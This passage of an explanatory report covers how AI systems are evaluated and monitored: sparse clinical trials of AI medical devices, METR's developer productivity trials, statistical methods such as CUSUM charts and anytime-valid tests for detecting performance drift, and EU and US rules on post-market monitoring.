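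MASAI seems to be among the trials the researchers missed. Transpara is FDA-cleared and MASAI is on the registry they used, but their breakdown includes no single-country trials outside the United States. Including MASAI would raise the number of trials but perhaps not the number with patient-centred outcomes, because they counted measures of diagnostic accuracy separately.

The count of three devices is therefore a minimum. Even if the search missed nine out of ten suitable evaluations, the total would be about 30 devices, or 2%. The other devices may still work, but doctors and patients have no public trial from which to judge their effect.

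Other reviews give higher figures because they count different things. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that companies reported a formal clinical trial to the FDA for 8.6% of devices, a retrospective analysis for 68.6%, and no clinical testing for 22.8%. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, found live or prospective evaluation in 8 of 20 studies. They searched for studies about putting AI into use in emergency departments, so their figure leaves out systems that nobody tried to evaluate there and is higher as a result.

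### When people won't work without the system

A randomised trial needs people who will accept either version, and such people can become hard to find once a tool is popular. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem with AI coding tools.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who worked on software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer), so a survey of the developers alone would have given the wrong direction for the effect.

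METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, they took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), METR calls these data an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps.

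More developers had refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. METR reports that 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI.

Keeping tasks out of a trial can have a large effect on the result. Suppose a developer has 300 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 100 of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is about 17%. If the developer keeps back 50 of the tasks where AI helps, only 50 of the remaining 250 benefit, and the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but these no longer represent the developer's work.

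Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This problem is more serious because it happens after the random assignment and makes the two groups of tasks different. If developers abandoned the hardest tasks when they had no AI, the average time without AI would be too low, and AI would seem to help less than it did. The recorded times were also unreliable because some developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running.

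METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the trial measured, but can't say how much more. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, adjusts METR's overall speed-up of about 6% for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favour AI. The adjusted speed-up is about 20%, which is meant to show how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

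Surveys can't easily supply the missing evidence. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

Other trial designs solve one problem but worsen another. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay could keep more developers in the study, but would cover less of their normal work.

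METR has since tried giving everyone the same task and randomising which AI model they use. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Some used Anthropic's Fable 5 and others its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could choose an easier task. But the pilot compared only two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much either model speeds up a company's developers in their ordinary work compared with using no AI.

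## How is a live system monitored when correct answers come late or rarely?

A system usually stays in use after its trial ends, and whoever runs it has to notice if it gets worse. The correct answer to a hospital alert's prediction arrives hours or weeks later, and a chat assistant's replies are usually never checked. Monitoring therefore relies on correct answers that are few or late, plus indirect signs of trouble.

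Most monitoring follows the same loop:

1. The system logs each input and output, with the time and the model version.
2. The team chooses a measure, such as the share of wrong replies.
3. It picks a random sample of cases for people to check, or waits for outcomes to arrive.
4. It compares the result with a reference, usually a period when the system worked well.
5. If the difference passes a limit that the team set in advance, the monitor raises an alarm.
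6. Someone looks for the cause, which might be a broken data feed, a new kind of patient or a change in the model.
7. The team acts, for example by repairing the feed, retraining the model or returning to an earlier version.

Although software detects many of the problems, people still do most of the investigating. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found that the most commonly reported difficulty, mentioned in 31 of them, was locating a fault among connected components. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, with 30.

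The choice of measure can make monitoring misleading. Faust et al. (2024) describe the monitoring of Control Tower, a model that the Mayo Clinic put into use in 2018 to find inpatients who need palliative care. The model predicts whether a patient will have a palliative care consultation. Consultations are easy to find in the record, but a high score can itself prompt one, which makes the prediction look right. A patient who needed a consultation but was given a low score and never got one counts as a correct negative.

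Early results can be misleading because bad outcomes often arrive before good ones. Suppose a model predicts readmission within 30 days. Ten days after discharge, some patients have already returned, but nobody can yet be recorded as having stayed out for 30 days. Counting only the patients whose outcomes are known gives a readmission rate of 100%, while counting everyone else as a success gives a rate that is too low. A fair comparison gives each group of patients the same follow-up time. The hospital can wait the full 30 days, or it can compare the ten-day readmission rate with that of an earlier month, which is faster but misses later returns.

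### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Repeated tests make false alarms more likely in monitoring, as they do in an A/B test. If nothing has changed, a team that runs an independent test at the 5% level every week for a year has this chance of at least one false alarm:

$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 93\%$$

The weekly test can be expected to raise two or three false alarms a year. The simplest remedy is to make it stricter. At the 0.1% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year falls to about 5%, but the test becomes slow to detect a real problem.

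For example, suppose reviewers check 400 random replies from a chat assistant each week, and 10% are normally wrong. The weekly count of wrong replies averages 40, with a standard deviation of 6. If the error rate rises to 11.5%, the average count becomes 46. The strict test raises an alarm only at around 60, so it would take about a year on average to detect the change. Each week's test uses only that week's count, even if most earlier weeks were slightly worse than normal.

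### Cumulative-sum charts

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. Factories have used such charts since the 1950s, and Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, propose adapting hospitals' existing quality-improvement methods to AI in a similar way. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the number of wrong replies in week *t*, the chart for the assistant could use this rule:

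$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-43),\qquad \text{alarm if } S_t>24$$

The 43 is halfway between the normal count of 40 and the count of 46 that the team wants to detect. In a normal week the sum tends to fall, but it can't go below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later problem. With weekly counts of 38, 47, 45, 49, 42, 48, 49 and 47, the sum goes 0, 4, 6, 12, 11, 16, 22 and 26. The alarm comes in the eighth week, although no single week reached 50, which is roughly where an ordinary test at the 5% level would raise an alarm.

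Choosing the alarm level means trading false alarms against delay. These are approximate averages for the example.

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Delay if errors rise to 11.5% | Delay if errors rise to 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 years | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 24 | 6 years | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 30 | 16 years | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |

At the highest level, false alarms are almost as rare as with the strict weekly test, but the chart detects the smaller rise in 10 weeks instead of a year. Large problems show up quickly at any of these levels.

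The right level depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes and how many charts the team runs. With 50 charts for different topics and groups of users, all set to 24, the team would get a false alarm about every six weeks. Fifteen of Naveed and colleagues' sources report problems with setting alert thresholds, which can produce so many alarms that engineers stop paying attention.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

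Some teams want to check the results after every case and still know how likely a false alarm is. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this, because they hold only for a sample size chosen in advance. It recommends *anytime-valid* tests, whose guarantee holds whenever the team checks, though its own experiments use simpler thresholds.

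Such a test works like a series of bets against the claim that all is well. The team starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each checked reply. If *p* is the normal error rate, *q* is the higher rate the team is worried about, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for a wrong reply and 0 for a right one, its money after reply *t* is:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\times\frac{q^{y_t}(1-q)^{1-y_t}}{p^{y_t}(1-p)^{1-y_t}}$$

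With *p* at 10% and *q* at 13%, each wrong reply multiplies the money by 1.3 and each right one by 0.967. If the error rate really is 10%, these bets break even on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever getting rich:

$$P(M_t\ge 1/\alpha \text{ for any } t)\le\alpha$$

A team that raises an alarm when its money reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks the results. If the error rate was 13% from the start, the team would need to check about 650 replies to raise the alarm, which is less than two weeks' worth.

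But the test is very slow to detect a problem that starts later. After a good year of 20,800 checked replies, the money would typically have shrunk to about 10<sup>−39</sup>. If the error rate then rose to 13%, winning it back would take almost another year. The CUSUM avoids this by never letting its sum go below zero. An anytime-valid test can do something similar by starting new bets regularly, as *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) does for models that assess credit risk. But if every new bet gets the full 5% allowance, the guarantee no longer covers the whole period, and the team can only control how often false alarms occur on average.

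Other methods extend the idea. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to check whether a system still meets a promised limit on errors. Under some conditions, it can also bound how long it takes to detect a violation. *WATCH* (2025) uses betting to test whether new data still follow the expected pattern. These guarantees cover false alarms caused by chance, but not errors caused by a biased sample or wrong labels.

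### Charts for patients whom staff treat

A CUSUM for a hospital alert has a further problem, because staff treat the patients the alert flags and so change their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, consider monitoring just the patients who got only standard care. Overall accuracy among these patients is misleading, because they are mostly low-risk and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the model changes. The researchers therefore compare patients with the same predicted risk and check whether their outcomes have changed.

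This works under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. This assumption can still hold when doctors also look at other recorded information, if the chart takes that information into account.

The second assumption allows doctors to use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain score would deteriorate under standard care, but only 30% of untreated patients with that score do, because doctors choose healthier patients to leave untreated. If this 10-point gap stays constant and the rate among untreated patients later rises to 36%, the rate for everyone with that score has risen to 46%. The untreated rate is too low, but it still shows correctly how much the overall rate has changed. If doctors had instead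 become worse at picking out healthier patients, the untreated rate could rise to 36% without any change in the model's accuracy.

In its simplest form, the chart adds up the differences between outcomes and predicted risks. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome of untreated patient *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the expected risk, the chart looks for the stretch ending now, starting at any patient τ, in which the total is furthest from zero:

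$$C_t=\max_{\tau\le t}\left|\sum_{i=\tau}^{t}(y_i-p_i)\right|$$

To set the alarm limit, the method simulates many sets of outcomes in which nothing has changed and measures how large *C<sub>t</sub>* gets by chance. It doesn't require an estimate of each patient's chance of treatment, but it needs an initial group of patients to establish the model's normal performance. In simulations, the false-alarm rate was too high when that group was small.

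Feng and colleagues also simulated different levels of doctors' trust in the model. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the model got worse mainly for those patients, the alarm came much later because few of the affected patients were left to monitor. When risks changed for low-scoring patients too, trust made little difference to the timing. If a hospital expects problems among the patients it is most likely to treat, they suggest collecting more information, for example by withholding the model's recommendations for some randomly chosen patients where that is ethical.

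Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large simulated change, the typical alarm came 80 patients later with a retrained model than with a fixed one. After a small change, fewer than half the runs produced an alarm, often because the retrained model's performance had already recovered. A late alarm therefore doesn't always mean that monitoring failed.

They then replayed old surgery records from the University of California, San Francisco, to see when the chart would have raised an alarm about a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. Monitoring started in December 2019. The chart began to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and COVID-19 had affected many patients' health. The chart couldn't show which of these was responsible. The researchers had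 also accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the alarm alone would have been only moderate evidence of a change.

In later work, Feng and colleagues compared measures a hospital could monitor, using a simulated model that predicts readmission and prompts follow-up appointments. The most familiar measure is the average share of the model's positive and negative predictions that are right. A second is those same shares within chosen groups of patients, and a third is whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group. They tested each measure with data from ordinary care and with data in which follow-up was partly random.

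The third option was consistently the best at detecting problems among the methods that allowed for the effect of treatment, especially when the problem was small or affected few patients. It also doesn't require a preliminary study of how doctors respond to the model. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because it can raise one when nothing has got worse, if the model was badly calibrated for a small group from the beginning.

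A simple chart that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect a problem and sometimes among the slowest. It did best when the whole population changed, partly because treatment had already made the model look worse before the change. Randomising follow-up helped only when the problem affected patients on the less common treatment. Otherwise, it slowed detection because it left fewer of the relevant patients to observe.

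Ansari and colleagues object that both of Feng's approaches test whether performance has changed without estimating by how much. They also note that the 2022 chart can lose statistical power as doctors' trust grows, which is when treatment distorts the ordinary accuracy figures most. Their correction estimates the size of the change, but it depends on knowing how well the treatment works. A hospital could use a chart to decide when to investigate and a correction like theirs to judge how serious the problem is.

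### Signals that need no correct answers

Methods that track errors directly can't start until labels arrive, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes. Until then, a team can watch other signals, each of which misses some kinds of failure.

| Signal | What it can reveal | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | New kinds of patients, questions or images | The change is harmless, or the outcomes change while the inputs do not |
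| Missing or late data | A broken or slow data feed | The data arrive on time but are wrong |
| Confidence or agreement | Cases that are unlike the training data | The model is confidently wrong, or several models share a mistake |
| Language-model grader | Bad replies in large volumes of text | The grader makes mistakes, or treats a new writing style differently |

Input drift is easy to measure but hard to interpret. With a million users a day, a change in their average age from 50.0 to 50.1 would be highly statistically significant (assuming a standard deviation of 18 years) but would probably make no difference to the system's accuracy. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that inputs can drift without hurting performance, though a hospital may still learn something from the drift about where the model works. Concept drift is more dangerous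 because an input monitor won't detect it if, for example, a new treatment changes patients' risk but not their measurements on arrival.

Missing and late data are often more informative. In the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, they increased before calibration worsened or at about the same time. But tracking them would miss a laboratory machine that reads 10% too high and still delivers complete data on time. A monitor would also have to check the values, for example by comparing the average result from each machine.

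A model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy only while the model stays well calibrated, which is often what the team is trying to find out. Agreement with other models is a more independent check. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a method that compares a commercial tool for detecting brain bleeds with five separately built models. If they disagree, radiologists know to look more carefully. A hospital can do this without access to the commercial tool's internals. The method would still miss errors that all six models make, such as overlooking a rare kind of bleed that none of them saw in training.

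Some methods try to turn such signals into a formal test. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes one for models that keep adjusting themselves to new data. The method raises an alarm when the lowest plausible error rate in live use exceeds the highest plausible error rate on the original data. One version needs no live labels but has to infer errors from another signal, so its alarms are only as reliable as the link between that signal and the actual errors.

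A team can also rerun a stored set of questions on a schedule to catch changes in the model itself, but most evaluation tools lack features that would help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 tools in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* and found that only 8.8% warn users when a score falls between runs and only 22.8% estimate the uncertainty in a score. Without that estimate, an engineer can't easily tell a real drop from ordinary variation.

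### Correcting a grader with a small sample

A language model can grade every reply from a chat assistant, but its errors don't average out as the number of replies grows. People can correct them by checking a small random sample. If *g* is the grader's verdict and *y* the human one, with 1 for a bad reply and 0 for a good one, the corrected share of bad replies is:

$$\hat{\pi}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-g_j)$$

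The first part is the grader's rate for all *N* replies, and the second is its average error on the *n* replies that people checked.

Suppose the grader flags 8% of 100,000 replies. People check a random 1,000 of the 100,000 and find 60 bad ones. In that sample, the grader flagged 80 replies, which included 50 of the 60 bad ones and 30 good ones. It therefore overstated the rate of bad replies by 2 percentage points, and subtracting this from 8% gives a corrected rate of 6%.

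The grader's own figure of 8% would have looked very reliable, with a margin of error of only about ±0.2 points. The corrected figure has a margin of about ±1.2 points, compared with ±1.5 for an estimate from the 1,000 human checks alone. In this example, using the grader narrows the margin as much as roughly 420 extra human checks would. A more accurate grader would narrow it further.

The correction has to be repeated because the grader's error rate can change. If a new version of the assistant writes longer replies and the grader tends to pass longer replies, last month's correction will no longer work. The same is true if the grader's supplier changes the model. People also have to check replies that the grader passed. If they check only flagged replies, they will find the 30 false alarms but not the 10 bad replies the grader missed, and the corrected estimate will be too low.

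Human reviewers also make mistakes, but this method treats their verdicts as the truth. For medical or legal questions, a small sample checked by specialists may be more useful than a large one checked by people who can't judge the answers.

### What a quiet monitor proves

If reviewers check 3,000 random replies and find no serious failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, by the same calculation as for a small staged release. A system with a million conversations a day could still have up to about 1,000 serious failures a day.

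The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the true failure rate could be 0.2% even when they find none in the sample. If reviewers can't notice a certain kind of security flaw, no sample they review, however large, can be used to estimate how common it is.

A team that reviews 400 replies a week needs seven or eight weeks to reach 3,000. If a new failure appeared last week, only the last 400 checks could have caught it, and 400 checks alone give a limit of about 0.75%. The team also can't treat 3,000 messages from 300 long conversations as 3,000 independent cases, because a problem in one message often carries over to the next.

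A CUSUM chart that has raised no alarm has similar limits. In the earlier example, a chart with an alarm level of 24 takes an average of eight weeks to raise an alarm after the error rate rises to 11.5%. Before relying on a monitor, a team can insert known failures into a copy of its data and measure how many the monitor detects and how long it takes.

### How often anyone tests the monitors

Few developers publish such tests. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring method or tool. The review found no formal evaluation for 45 of these, offline or controlled tests for 24, and an evaluation in live use for only nine.

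The total partly reflects which sources the researchers chose to include, since 39 are websites for monitoring tools, which tend to advertise a product rather than test it. Eight of the 24 academic sources that present a method tested it in live use, compared with one of the 54 others. Some vendors instead report how much people use their product. One says it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, which shows that the software can handle a lot of data but not that it finds problems.

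The evidence is especially thin for chat assistants and other generative AI, where most of the sources are vendors. Even published evaluations mostly measure things like detection accuracy and speed, and rarely measure whether engineers fixed problems sooner or users were better off. No source covered all five parts of the system that Naveed and colleagues distinguish, from the incoming data to the effect on users, and only eight covered four. A team that monitors only the model may see quality drop but be unable to trace the problem to the software that supplies the data.

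### What regulators require or propose

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide a "high-risk" AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance actively and systematically throughout its lifetime. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, and each company needs a written plan for it. The article doesn't set a sample size, an alarm level or a maximum delay.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from that August. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the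 second group, so the later date applies to a hospital alert that counts as a high-risk medical device.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the postponement covers the obligations in Chapter III of the Act. The duty to monitor systems after they reach the market is in Article 72, which belongs to a different chapter. In practice, that duty should start on the same dates as the Chapter III obligations, because Chapter III defines which systems are high-risk and requires their providers to include post-market monitoring in their quality management.

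A general chat assistant is usually not a high-risk system under the Act. Its underlying model comes under separate rules, which require providers of the most capable models to track and report serious incidents. These reports depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to the model, so a slow rise in wrong answers could go unreported.

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. For AI devices, the agency's December 2024 guidance lets a company describe planned changes to a model in advance, along with how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new authorisation for each one. In September 2025, the FDA requested public comments on how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in real use and what should trigger a closer look. The request created no new duty to monitor.

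Proposals differ on how many devices should have special monitoring. Stanford HAI suggests that policymakers consider requiring it from healthcare AI vendors. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, would concentrate it on devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leave the rest to existing safety processes. This would save effort, but if "unpredictable" covers only models whose output can vary for the same input, the rule would miss failures like those Kopanitsa observed. Those models were fixed and would give the same output for the same input, yet they became less accurate as their data got worse.

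The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in use and plan how to collect user feedback, respond to incidents and shut systems down. Like the EU's rules, it leaves the statistics to the organisation, so a company could follow it without using a well-designed method such as CUSUM, or even without anyone checking the results.

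### Privacy and outside access

Monitoring requires records of a system's inputs, which are often the most private data it handles. A hospital alert's log contains medical histories, and people tell chat assistants things they might not tell a friend. Ten of Naveed and colleagues' sources describe privacy or data rules as an obstacle, for example because sending logs to an outside monitoring service would break a company's own policy. Six offer partial solutions, such as access controls and records of who looked at the data. How to detect drift without exposing individual records remains an open problem.

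A team can reduce the risk by keeping full records for a short time and only summaries, such as daily counts of missing values, for longer. But the team can't recheck a case from its summary. If it discovers a new kind of failure in June, it can't find out whether the failure was already happening in January. The AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, say otherwise.

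A sample may also be unrepresentative if it includes only conversations that users let the company review. Users who refuse may ask about more sensitive subjects, where the assistant could behave differently.

Each organisation involved may hold only part of the data. The company that built a hospital alert may never learn what happened to the patients, while the hospital has that information but may not be able to inspect the model. Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, providers are expected to use data from the organisations that run their systems, but those organisations can share it only if contracts and privacy rules allow.

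Under the AI Act, authorities that give reasons will be able to demand a high-risk system's logs, as far as the provider controls those logs. The Act gives independent researchers no similar right. They can prove that a failure happens by sending their own test questions to a public chat assistant or by studying conversations that users have donated. To measure how often it happens, they would need a random sample of the assistant's real traffic, which they usually can't get.
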